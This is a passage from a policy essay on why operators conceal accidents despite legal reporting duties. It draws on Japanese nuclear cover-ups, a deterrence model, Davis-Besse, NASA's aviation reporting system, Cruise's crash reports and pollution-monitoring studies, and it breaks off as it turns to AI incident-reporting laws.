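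Estimating the hidden part requires a way to measure detection. Economists have done this elsewhere. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, allowed for violations that inspectors miss.

TEPCO's two internal searches give some idea of how hard detection was in Japan. In its 2002 check, the company spent about five months and 14,800 person-days reviewing some 7.96 million pages, according to its 2007 report, but missed the eight nuclear cases. Some were outside the check's scope, and in others the paperwork was consistent. In the later search, TEPCO held group discussions with about 1,900 employees and interviewed some 60 people with long experience of inspections, including retired staff. These conversations led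 people to volunteer what they knew. One person said they had already mentioned one of the cases in 2002, when investigators had found no documents to confirm it. Nobody knows what the second search missed, so a detection rate can't be calculated, but the searches suggest that asking people can uncover cases that reading files does not.

The total number of truthful reports is almost as hard to establish. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Events at Nuclear Facilities and Radioisotope Licensees in FY 1996-2016* lists 212 events at commercial reactors in the eleven years to March 2007, but it was not designed for estimating how often operators concealed events. The table above contains two hidden events at commercial reactors from those years, Onagawa-1 and Shika-1, which would suggest a concealment rate of about one in a hundred. However, Shika-1 is missing from the list, which sorts ratings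 by the year in which events occurred and has no level 2 event at a commercial reactor in 1999, even though the company had confessed years before the list was compiled. Monju, the waste plant fire and JCO appear at levels 1, 3 and 4, but are not marked as cases of concealment.

The number of reports each year also changes for reasons unrelated to honesty. Reports from commercial reactors fell from 23 in the year to March 2009 to none in the two years to March 2015, when hardly any reactor was running. TEPCO's count of 216 troubles reported at its three plants by March 2024 is not directly comparable with its nearly 200 falsifications, because the first figure counts faults and the second counts deceptions during inspections.

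The reporting threshold also changed. Japan Press Weekly's *At 4 other N-plants, control rods fell off* (2007) describes slipped control rods at five reactors besides Shika-1. The companies had not told the government, arguing that no emergency shutdown had followed and the rules did not require a report. Under the rule that NISA then proposed, failing to report these incidents would have counted as concealment. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *原子力規制委員会発足(平成２４年９月19日)以降に報告を受けた原子炉等規制法に基づく法令報告事象の分類* (2020), a breakdown of reports by type, records one report of this kind between September 2012 and December 2020.

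### What the cases can still show

PNC was legally bound to report the 1997 fire truthfully, but its managers repeated the published statement in the statutory report, knowing it was wrong. This one case disproves the claim that a legal duty is enough by itself to ensure truthful reporting, however many honest reports there are elsewhere.

The same case is weaker evidence against the claim that scandal alone deters concealment. PNC falsified the report fifteen months after the Monju leak, but it was more open with its film the second time, and the managers at fault ran a different plant. One repeat shows that exposure doesn't reliably stop an operator from concealing incidents, but exposure may still make concealment less common.

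We can go further with the most serious accidents, because their total is nearly known. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's list has three events above level 1 at reactors and other nuclear facilities between August 1992, when Japan began using the international scale, and March 2010. Adding Shika-1 makes four. Hokuriku hid Shika-1 completely, and PNC falsified its report on the waste plant fire. JCO reported its accident within the hour. For the fourth, a level 2 event in the year to March 1994, the list gives only the rating. Operators therefore failed in their duty to report the accident itself in at least two of the four cases, compared with roughly one in a hundred routine events.

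This is the best argument for taking the Japanese record seriously. The contrast is what one would expect if operators report events that have minor consequences for them and hide those with serious consequences, and any serious accident still hidden would raise the failure rate. Part of the gap comes from closer scrutiny of serious accidents, since investigators would hardly have checked a 10:22 inspection time after a trivial fault. But scrutiny cannot explain Shika-1, which nobody investigated until the company confessed.

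The strongest argument against relying on the record is that it includes no operators who faced the same pressure without a duty to report. Four accidents are also a very small sample. Companies may have reported many of the 212 events only because of the duty, and a list of the duty's failures cannot measure that benefit. The slipped control rods give limited evidence of what happens without a duty. The companies at all five reactors believed that the law did not require a report, and the government heard nothing about the incidents until 2007.

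## Why would an operator break a duty to report?

Japanese operators reported most minor faults, but they hid or misdescribed at least two of their four most serious accidents. Operators no more dishonest than anyone else would do the same if they simply weighed what they would lose by reporting an accident against what they would lose by hiding it.

### When concealment pays

Suppose an operator has had an accident that nobody outside knows about. Reporting it honestly will cost the operator a sum R through consequences such as a shutdown order, a delayed permit or a loss of public support. R excludes repairs, which the operator pays for either way. If the operator conceals the accident and is exposed, it pays R plus a penalty F for lying. If nobody finds out, it pays neither. If the probability of exposure is p, concealment costs p × (R + F) on average, which is less than the cost of reporting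 whenever p is below R / (R + F).

All the sums in this table are invented except the 200,000 yen, which was the maximum fine for each PNC official over the 1997 fire.

| Cost of an honest report (R) | Extra penalty for concealment (F) | Concealment pays if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion yen | 200,000 yen | 0.99998 |
| 10 billion yen | 40 billion yen | 0.2 |
| 1 billion yen | 4 billion yen | 0.2 |
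| 10 billion yen | 4 billion yen | 0.71 |
| 100 billion yen | 4 billion yen | 0.96 |

With an extra penalty of only 200,000 yen, an operator with a 99.9% chance of exposure would still save almost 10 million yen on average by lying. No inspectorate catches 99.9% of cover-ups, so the fine could hardly have influenced a purely financial decision. If the extra penalty is four times R, concealment pays only when the operator expects fewer than one in five cover-ups to come to light. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that about a third of corporate frauds come to light. At that rate, F would have to be at least twice R, or 20 billion yen in this example, which is 100,000 times the fine.

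The last three rows keep F at 4 billion yen while R grows. A fixed penalty deters least when the accident is worst, a weakness of any law that caps its fines, including California's SB 53. Large accidents attract more investigators, which raises p and partly offsets this, though that did not happen at Shika-1.

The model also separates two kinds of punishment that the Nuclear Safety Commission did not distinguish when it worried that strict responsibility leads to cover-ups. Harsher punishment for having an accident raises R, which makes concealment more attractive, while harsher punishment for lying about it raises F, which makes concealment less attractive.

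Recent evidence for the first effect comes from *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (Gauriot and Wisniewska, 2026), a study of a large increase in speeding penalties in Queensland, Australia. When offences carried more penalty points, more people named someone else as the driver, apparently to shift the blame. Higher fines alone reduced reoffending only slightly, but higher fines and extra points together reduced it by 4.6 percentage points. These effects may differ in size for a nuclear operator, which has more to lose than a driver and more staff to help hide things.

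### A discount for operators who own up

The government can also lower the penalty for reporting. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how large this reduction should be. In its model, an offender who confesses pays a sanction r, and one who stays silent pays a larger sanction s if the authority catches them, which happens with probability p. An offender will confess if r is no more than p × s. This is the same condition as before, with r in place of R and s in place of R + F.

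The best policy sets r equal to p × s. If the authority catches one silent offender in five and the sanction is 50 billion yen, it should charge those who confess 10 billion, or 5 billion if it catches only one in ten. This does not make offending more attractive, because a silent offender faces the same cost on average. The authority also saves money because it doesn't need to examine anyone who confesses. With 1,000 offenders, a 20% chance of examination and a cost of 1 million yen per examination, it would save 200 million yen.

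The result assumes that offenders know p, that examinations reveal the truth, and that handling confessions costs little. Kaplow and Shavell relaxed some of these assumptions. If offenders dislike risk, the case for a discount is stronger, because a confession replaces a gamble with a known sum. Errors in examination also strengthen the case, since the authority must then examine people more often to deter them, and each confession saves more. The cost of handling reports can make the scheme not worth running, which is one reason police do not ask drivers to report their own improper turns.

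For Japan, the most doubtful assumption is that the authority controls r. Even if the STA had pardoned PNC completely for the Monju leak, an honest report would still have had serious consequences for PNC, because many of them came from the governor, the residents and the courts. Regulators could reduce only some of these consequences, as they did with the 2003 rule on tolerable cracks. In the 2007 review, the expired time limits may have unintentionally reduced the penalty for reporting.

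Kaplow and Shavell also considered offences of differing seriousness, and concluded that the authority should examine non-reporters most often, because staying silent is the lie that costs any offender least. The STA did the opposite with JCO when it treated the company's lack of reportable events as a reason not to inspect it.

They suggested three reasons why people still fail to report. The discount may be too small, offenders may underestimate the risk or not realise that they have broken a rule, and some may know that they are unlikely to get caught. The last reason fits JCO's managers but not PNC's, at least at Monju.

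### What PNC's managers may have misjudged

The exposure of the tapes harmed PNC far more than the leak itself should have, although other causes also contributed to Monju's long shutdown. If PNC's managers were making the calculation above, they got it badly wrong, and the question is which part they misjudged.

The managers had little reason to think that p was low, because prefectural officials knew about the leak, could enter the building and were certain to want to see the room. They more likely underestimated F. No law set a penalty for misleading broadcasters, so the legal value of F was close to zero, and with F at zero, concealment can never leave an operator worse off than honesty. But the real penalty was political, and managers who consulted only the statute would have missed it. The prime minister expressed disgust in public, and the governor stopped believing what PNC told the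 prefecture.

Offenders also learn more about their risk of getting caught as time passes. In the model in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, each offender receives private information about that risk and can then come forward. PNC received a very clear warning on 11 December 1995, when prefectural officials filmed the wrecked room, but it took another nine days to admit that it had cut the tape.

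Part of the explanation may be that confessing costs more after a first lie. In the invented example where R is 10 billion yen and F is 40 billion, an operator that has already lied, and gets no discount for correcting itself, must pay the full 50 billion to confess. If lying for longer adds only another 5 billion, the operator will keep lying unless the chance of exposure is above 50/55, or 0.91, compared with 0.2 before the first lie. PNC's managers faced a version of this choice after the 1997 fire, when they found that a statement already made public was false and looked for a witness to support it. A large discount for early correction would help, and Kaplow and Shavell argue that the discount should shrink as the authority collects evidence.

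Managers decide whether to report, and the risks they face differ from the operator's. A manager who reports an embarrassing fault may suffer for it the same week. A manager who hides it may have retired or changed jobs by the time it comes out, since nine of the fifteen cases compared earlier took more than four years to surface. Prosecution is also unlikely. According to *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial*, Japanese prosecutors bring charges only when they are nearly certain of a conviction. Panels of citizens can overrule them, but the nine prosecutions that resulted from a 2009 reform led to convictions for only two of the 13 people charged. Those acquitted included three former TEPCO executives charged with negligence over Fukushima. These cases were not about false reports, and a court did convict six JCO employees, so managers could not count on escaping punishment. Still, a manager at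 PNC or TEPCO could reasonably have been more afraid of angering a superior than of being prosecuted.

Iino, who taught engineering ethics at Kanazawa, writes that managers, some of them former engineers, decided on the Monju cover-up. Their reasons are not on record, so self-protection is an inferred motive. It is a more plausible motive at Chubu Electric, where a team already reprimanded for slow progress could expect further reprimands if it produced an awkward earthquake estimate.

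### The promise of complete safety

Iino's explanation begins with the pressure on PNC before the accident. Neighbours and anti-nuclear groups kept asking whether its reactors were absolutely safe, and PNC "felt constrained" to answer yes. Iino adds that engineers know that nothing is absolutely safe, but political pressure sometimes forces managers to say otherwise.

In the model, the promise raised R. In *「もんじゅ」事故をどう生かすか*, a 1996 article on what to learn from Monju, Kazuhisa Mori pointed out that fast reactors worldwide had leaked sodium more than 150 times, while Japan's had never leaked before the Monju accident. Mori was an executive at the industry's association and had reason to play the accident down, but his comparison suggests that much of the harm an honest report would do to PNC came from the contrast with its promise. In a talk that March, Mori blamed both sides for this, saying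 that promoters and opponents of nuclear power kept so closely to their official positions that the truth was hard to find.

There is reason for some caution about Iino's account. In *Three Teaching Case Studies of Accidents in Nuclear Energy Development in Japan*, Iino thanks people at PNC and its successor for discussing the accidents openly. PNC's staff would find it comfortable to think that the public forced them to promise too much, though they could have refused to make the promise. Still, the government later acted as if the promise had been a mistake. In March 2001 the Nuclear Safety Commission approved a white paper declaring that "none can say nuclear energy is absolutely safe", which operators could quote to neighbours who asked about safety.

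The way regulators worked may have strengthened the promise. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, which reviewed the disaster ten years later, compares Japanese nuclear regulation to homework. The regulator sets the tasks, the operator completes them, and both treat a pass as proof of safety. The alternative is to set an objective, such as protecting residents in an accident, and let the operator work out how to meet it. Under the homework approach, a serious fault embarrasses the regulator that gave the pass as well as the operator. The approach also gives staff a reason to focus on getting a passing answer rather than on the danger, as Chubu's staff did with their earthquake waves.

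Others point to Japanese culture more broadly. Iino found few Japanese stories about engineers who had acted heroically on their own, and thought this was because the culture does not expect individuals to put things right by themselves. Kurokawa and Ninomiya (2018), in *Examining Regulatory Capture*, argue that a mindset shared by many Japanese must change to accept an "obligation to dissent".

Culture probably matters, but it cannot by itself explain why some staff reported routine faults while others hid chain reactions, since they worked in the same culture. When Iino asked students whether they would have joined the cover-up, a third said they might, although they thought it very stupid. Iino gives no figure for students elsewhere, so we cannot tell whether a third is high. Some Chubu employees did question the earthquake data, but they needed someone to listen to them.

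### Regulators with a stake in the outcome

The authority also affects an operator's calculation, because it influences both p and F. The STA's stake in the fuel programme gave it a reason to keep both low. It barely inspected JCO, but in 1997 it filed a criminal complaint against PNC. By then PNC had lied to the STA in a report that the agency had to defend in public, and this may have outweighed the agency's interest in the programme.

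Career links brought regulators and operators closer. Retired Japanese officials often took jobs in industries they had supervised, a custom known as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". An official who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid making enemies. People also moved the other way, and a PNC employee on secondment to the STA reviewed JCO's licence application. But no account of the fifteen cases identifies an official who was lenient with an operator in the hope of a job, so it is plausible but not established that these links affected reporting.

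The best-known version of this argument comes from the parliamentary inquiry into Fukushima, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, the co-author of *Examining Regulatory Capture*. The inquiry was the first independent commission that Japan's parliament had set up, and it interviewed more than 1,000 people before reporting in July 2012. It called the accident man-made and blamed regulatory capture, meaning the agencies had come to serve the industry instead of the public.

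The inquiry's evidence mostly concerned safety standards. TEPCO feared that new requirements would interfere with its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits, so it lobbied against them through the power companies' federation. Japan had no rule requiring old plants to meet new standards. After the earthquake guidelines changed in 2006, TEPCO decided internally to postpone its final assessment of Fukushima Daiichi from June 2009 to January 2016, and NISA tacitly accepted the delay.

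Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, warn that observers diagnose capture too easily. They accept that it exists, but they want proof that policy moved away from a defensible account of the public interest and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended and worked to bring about this shift. They compare suspicious circumstances to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder, which justifies investigating the son but not convicting him. They think US airline regulation probably comes closest to meeting their standard, but they have doubts even about that case.

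By this test, the inquiry has a fairly good case for capture on earthquake standards, since TEPCO had a motive and lobbied, and the rules stayed weak. The case that the STA was captured is much weaker. Kurokawa and Ninomiya write that the agency was established in the 1950s to help promote the nuclear industry. The government gave it a conflict of interest from the beginning, so PNC did not have to capture it. This affects the remedy, because a government can remove a conflict it created by moving an office to another ministry, but it must keep resisting an industry that lobbies.

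Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which makes regulation worse than none, from weak capture, which only reduces its benefits. Japan's regulators appear to have been weakly captured, since they shut reactors and prosecuted PNC. In 2018, however, Kurokawa and Ninomiya called the changes that came with the Nuclear Regulation Authority cosmetic. The authority's refusal to let Tsuruga-2 restart in 2024 is evidence against that view, but their criticism of inspections was reasonable. They cite Philippe Jamet, who led an IAEA mission in 2016 and wanted inspectors to be free to go anywhere in any plant at any time. Without that freedom, p stays low for anything inspectors cannot see.

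Monju needed local consent in practice, though not in law. The operator's own timeline from August 2001, published by Fukui Prefecture, shows that it asked in December 2000 for prior consent to its planned modifications, six months before it applied to the state for a permit. Anything the operator told the prefecture could therefore become a reason to withhold consent, which raised R. But the prefecture could also send officials to look, and at Monju they exposed PNC faster than anyone else did. Removing the prefecture's influence would have lowered R, but it would also have made concealment safer for the operator.

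### State programmes and private companies

PNC and JCO broke their duties under different kinds of pressure. PNC was protecting a national programme whose supporters feared that one leak could end it. A fine on PNC would have come out of public money, and the government was unlikely to close a corporation it had created to carry out its own policy. In 1998 the government only renamed PNC and trimmed its work. Kaplow and Shavell assume that a sanction can go as high as the offender's wealth, an assumption that hardly fits a state body. The sanctions that could have hurt PNC were the loss of the programme and of its managers' careers.

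JCO was under commercial pressure, partly from the government. According to Nuclear Engineering International, MITI made the power companies cut their rates by an average of 4.21% in 1996 and 4.67% in 1998, and the companies looked abroad for cheaper fuel. JCO's pre-tax profit fell from 400 million yen to 97 million between 1993 and 1998. This pressure came too late to explain the buckets, but it made returning to the slower approved method harder. For JCO, R was the cost of doing the work properly on every order, not the cost of admitting an accident.

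JCO's managers also overlooked that the practice they were hiding could cause an accident and so be discovered, a risk that an ordinary cover-up does not carry. The safety committee saw no danger of a chain reaction in the new methods, so nobody would have considered this risk. When a chain reaction did occur, JCO lost its licence. Its parent company, Sumitomo Metal Mining, had indicated within weeks of the accident that it might leave the nuclear business if JCO lost the licence.

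The power companies were private too, but the country depended on them for electricity, so the authority could credibly threaten only a temporary shutdown, not permanent closure. A temporary shutdown could still be very expensive, as TEPCO found when it had to stop all 17 of its reactors. But shutdowns raise R as well as F. An operator that expects to lose months of production after an honest report has a strong reason to keep quiet, unless the authority imposes a clearly longer shutdown for a lie than for the fault itself.

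## Have reporting duties held up better in other industries?

Japan's nuclear record has no comparison group, but other industries have run reporting systems with very different chances of exposure, consequences for honesty and penalties for lying. Their record is mixed. American nuclear operators and a driverless-car company have misled regulators much as PNC did, while airline crews voluntarily submit more than 10,000 reports a month. The most reliable evidence comes from pollution control, where economists have compared similar plants and cities under different rules.

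### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks plant operators more closely than the STA checked PNC. Operators must telephone the commission within one, four or eight hours of a serious event, depending on the type, and send a written "licensee event report" within 60 days. NRC resident inspectors work at every plant and can go where they like.

In early 2001, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found and reported cracks in metal nozzles that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. That August, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the operators of similar plants how well they had inspected their own nozzles. The operator of Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, gave false answers. The NRC's notice of violation, *EA-05-071*, found that the operator had "willfully provided incomplete and inaccurate information". According to the U.S. Department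 of Justice, three people were accused of writing that engineers had been able to inspect parts of the lid that nobody could inspect. Two were also charged over photo captions that falsely suggested the lid was in good general condition.

The commission had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001 but let the plant run until mid-February. In March 2002 workers found that leaking coolant had corroded a hole through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold in the reactor's pressure. The plant stayed shut for two years.

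Resident inspectors had not prevented this. The lid sat under insulation in a part of the plant that staff could examine only during a refuelling shutdown. The commission's review found that inspectors had known of indirect signs, such as filters clogging with rust, but had not connected them to the lid. The lies came to light because another operator had reported its cracks honestly, which led the commission to ask a question that only a physical inspection could settle. Japan's companies kept quiet about their slipped control rods, so its regulator had no reason to ask the other plants a similar question.

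The commission proposed a fine of $5.45 million, more than double its previous record, according to the Southeast Missourian. NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005) assigns $5 million of this to running the plant with the leak and $450,000 to all the other violations, including the false information. A breakdown by Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate penalties, lists $110,000 for failing to give complete and accurate information. An operator that considered only these fines would have had a reason to hide a leak, because the fine for running the plant with one was much larger than the fine for lying about it.

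In January 2006 the operator agreed to pay $28 million in the criminal case over the false statements, at least sixty times what the commission had fined it for them. Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) reports that the company could not legally pass either fine on to its customers. Juries later convicted two of the three people charged and acquitted the third. These penalties were far heavier than anything PNC faced, but they came four years after the hole was found, and the people who wrote the false answers may never have considered them.

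### NASA's reporting system for airline crews

American aviation instead tried to make honest reporting less risky. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident some weeks earlier, but NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* notes that the warning had circulated only inside United. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, set up a reporting programme the following spring.

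The FAA soon decided that it should not receive the reports itself. Under an agreement of August 1975, crews, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and returns the part of the form that identifies the sender, who keeps it as a receipt. The FAA has promised not to ask for identities and may not use the reports to take action against anyone. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) records no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

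If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it may record the violation but will not fine the person or suspend their licence, provided they can show they reported it within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent, must not involve a crime or an accident, and must be the person's first in five years. This is close to the discount that Kaplow and Shavell recommended, with the sanction for confessing set at zero. The deadline matters because it makes people report before they know whether anyone has noticed.

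NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and 8,841 a month in 2023, when the total passed two million. The total had reached 2.3 million by April 2026, according to NASA's newsletter. This is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes in large numbers when doing so protects them and takes little effort. The reports also lead to practical changes, as when Los Angeles airport agreed after one report to enlarge and move a painted cross that pilots could miss in bad weather.

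The number of reports is weaker evidence of safety or truthfulness. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the count partly reflects how much people fly. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA does not verify the reports, and FAA's *Business Rules* states that fewer than 20% enter the public database. By the end of 2023 NASA had issued 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an entry in an aviation safety encyclopaedia, advises caution about any statistic based on the number of reports alone. Many pilots probably file partly to qualify for the waiver.

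A later change at the FAA shows how hard such counts are to interpret. AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses* reports that recorded air traffic incidents rose from 1,895 in the year ending September 2011 to 4,394 in the following year. The FAA attributed the rise to better reporting, since controllers could now report without fear of punishment and some sites had begun to report automatically. Congress's auditors doubted that this explained the whole increase. Even if it did, the effects of the two changes cannot be separated using the totals, because the FAA made both changes together.

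NASA's system also does not cover the kind of event that PNC and Hokuriku Electric concealed. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached, and the waiver does not apply to them. The system also protects individuals, whereas the legal duty in Japan fell on a company that risked losing its reactor. The aviation evidence is therefore strongest for near misses.

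### Cruise's account of the San Francisco crash

Driverless cars are the closest precedent for AI developers, because young technology companies run them and software does the driving. Since 2021, the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software had not detected that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres).

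The fullest account of the company's response is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. The firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, but it was working for Cruise and GM. Smith (2024), a law scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, pointed out that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

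Early news stories blamed only the Cruise car. Executives had a 14-second clip showing that the other driver had hit the woman first, and they spent the night trying to correct the story. One complained that the company was "so afraid of releasing an exonerating video". They showed journalists a slowed-down version that ended just before the Cruise car struck her. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, also made a four-second version showing only the first collision, although the law firm found no sign that anyone used it with regulators.

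At 3:45 a.m. an engineer wrote in Cruise's crisis channel that the car had moved on with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees knew this before the company met with officials later that day, including some of those who would brief them. The briefers planned to play the full 45-second video without explaining it, and expected officials to ask about anything that concerned them.

That plan failed. In the call with NHTSA, the connection was poor, the presenter paused the video at the moment of impact and did not resume it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Officials from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also left their meeting unaware of the dragging. Some had looked away from the video in shock, and it may have frozen.

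Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that same day, but its written reports were incomplete. The rules required "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and the lawyer and communications director who were supposed to approve it did not discuss whether to mention the dragging. A week later the same paralegal filed a second report, which no lawyer had reviewed. It repeated the first and stated that there were no updates. Cruise first included the dragging in its report of 3 November, according to NHTSA's consent order, after GM had urged it to do so.

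By then the regulators had found out for themselves. NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching the film it had requested. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers. Vogt first described the dragging publicly that day. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, as Newsday reported.

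Cruise's fines were small. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) charged its maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days Cruise withheld information, or $112,500 (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, and the CPUC asked it in a ruling to explain why it should not pay more. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced a $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024, with prosecution deferred for three years if Cruise kept to the terms. The three fines total about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million Cruise paid the injured woman (SFist, 2024).

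Losing the permit cost Cruise much more, but the DMV cited both the car's dangerous behavior and Cruise's failure to disclose it, so an honest briefing might not have saved the permit. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, when the service also faced high costs and strong competition.

The law firm found no evidence that anyone had intended to mislead regulators, but Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of filing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Neither source is neutral, since the law firm was working for Cruise and Cruise made the admission to avoid a trial. Cruise sent NHTSA the full film on the first day, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to deceive the agency. However, it inexcusably repeated the false report a week later, and it also had to amend four reports on other crashes. The most likely explanation is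 that executives were preoccupied with proving the other driver's guilt, preferred not to dwell on the worst fact, and left the legal duty to report to someone too junior to challenge them.

### Monju and Cruise compared

| | Monju, 1995 | Cruise, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| When staff had the worst evidence | About six hours after the leak | About six hours after the crash |
| What journalists saw | A short tape of intact pipes and clean floors | A clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman |
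| What the national regulator got | Not the 2 a.m. film, which its investigators found two weeks later | The full film on the first day, but two written reports without the dragging |
| What exposed the omission | Prefectural and STA officials who entered the plant | Officials who watched the film and told another agency |
| Operator's public admission | In stages over five weeks | After 22 days |
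| Fines | None recorded | About $2.1 million |

Both operators had a partial defence that they were eager to publicise. PNC's leak had not released radioactivity, and Cruise's car had not caused the first collision. Both edited their footage to support that defence. Cruise, a Californian company with an American owner, did so within hours of its accident, which suggests that the Monju tapes had less to do with Japanese culture than many accounts imply.

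But PNC also lied about what footage it had and when it had first entered the room. Cruise's written reports look more like PNC's 1997 report on the waste plant fire, in which an early mistake survived because nobody responsible for the document wanted to reopen it. Cruise could easily have corrected its mistake. It had given NHTSA the film, so an accurate second report would have revealed nothing the agency could not already see, and the company's lawyers could have avoided a criminal charge by adding one sentence.

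In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crashes, when the rules generally allowed one or five days. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, since fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025). NHTSA tried to check that explanation with its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla also marks the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes as confidential, so the regulator can read them but journalists and researchers, who might notice an omission, cannot.

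### Studies with a comparison group

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu studied China's switch from manual to automatic air-pollution monitoring. Local officials had controlled the old readings, and their careers depended partly on clean air. The new monitors sent data straight to the central government. Cities switched on different days, which gave the researchers 654 before-and-after comparisons. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of fine dust, jumped by 35% at the switch and stayed higher. Satellite measurements showed no matching jump in actual pollution.

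This is close to the natural experiment that Japan lacks. The air did not suddenly get worse, and no new penalty took effect on the same day in each city, so the change in measurement is by far the most likely cause of the gap. Some of the gap could reflect technical differences between the instruments. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that the old figures had misled people about when to protect themselves.

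*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a test of a different remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and an auditor who reported high pollution could lose the client. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, while independent checks put the true share at 59%. The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new arrangement. They assigned each of these plants an auditor, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy.

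Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as complying. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at once and reported more honestly only where the rules had changed, so it is hard to blame the earlier falsehoods on a few dishonest people. Plants under the new arrangement also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. But it does show that falsification on this scale can fall quickly without higher penalties for factories.

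More inspections do not always help. In a second Gujarat experiment, published in 2018, the same four economists more than doubled the rate of inspection for randomly chosen plants and found only a slight improvement in compliance. The regulator was already inspecting the plants it suspected most, so the extra visits mostly reached ordinary offenders it was unlikely to punish. Predictable checks are weaker still. Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) examined American sites where monitors ran only one day in six, on a published schedule. Satellite data showed air pollution about 1.6% worse on unmonitored days. JCO's crew had a similar incentive to tidy up before the STA's patrols.

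Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) used records of American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had voluntarily promised the government that they would find and disclose their own violations. Plants were more likely to keep this promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor compliance history were much less likely to keep it. Plants chose whether to make the promise, so this evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment. But it gives reason to doubt the promises to reform that companies such as TEPCO and Chubu made after they had been caught.

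### Detection and penalties

Penalties explain little of the difference between these cases. Davis-Besse's operator paid about thirteen times as much over its false statements as Cruise did over its reports, and the American air crews who report most freely usually face no penalty. Cruise's $2.1 million was also too small to deter much. If an honest report had cost the company $100 million (an invented figure), and exposure after staying silent had cost the same plus the fines, silence would have been more expensive on average only if the chance of exposure were above about 98%.

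Omissions came to light sooner when someone outside the company had independent evidence. NHTSA had Cruise's video within a day, and the dragging came out within weeks. At Davis-Besse, nobody outside the plant could see the lid, and the false account of its inspections went back to 1996. The Chinese study supports this with a much larger sample. It found that figures became more accurate when the people with a reason to falsify them lost control of the instruments.

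Detection still has to lead to consequences. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (2025), by Greenstone, Pande, Ryan and Anant Sudarshan, reports an experiment with about 300 large coal-burning plants in the city of Surat, also in Gujarat. All the plants had to install continuous monitors, but only a randomly chosen group had to buy permits for the emissions recorded. That group emitted 20% to 30% less than the others. The experiment measured pollution rather than honesty, but operators have little to fear from a monitor if nobody acts on its readings.

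Monitors also work best on things that happen constantly, such as smoke from a chimney, whereas a reactor operator may have one serious accident in thirty years. Regulators depend on people who know about hidden practices, such as JCO's use of buckets, to report them. The aviation system encourages such people to report by protecting them, but it withdraws the protection after an accident, which is when PNC's managers and Cruise's executives had most to hide.

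## What must AI developers report today?

California was the first American state to require AI developers to report incidents. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition of a reportable incident, and the European Union has a separate reporting requirement.

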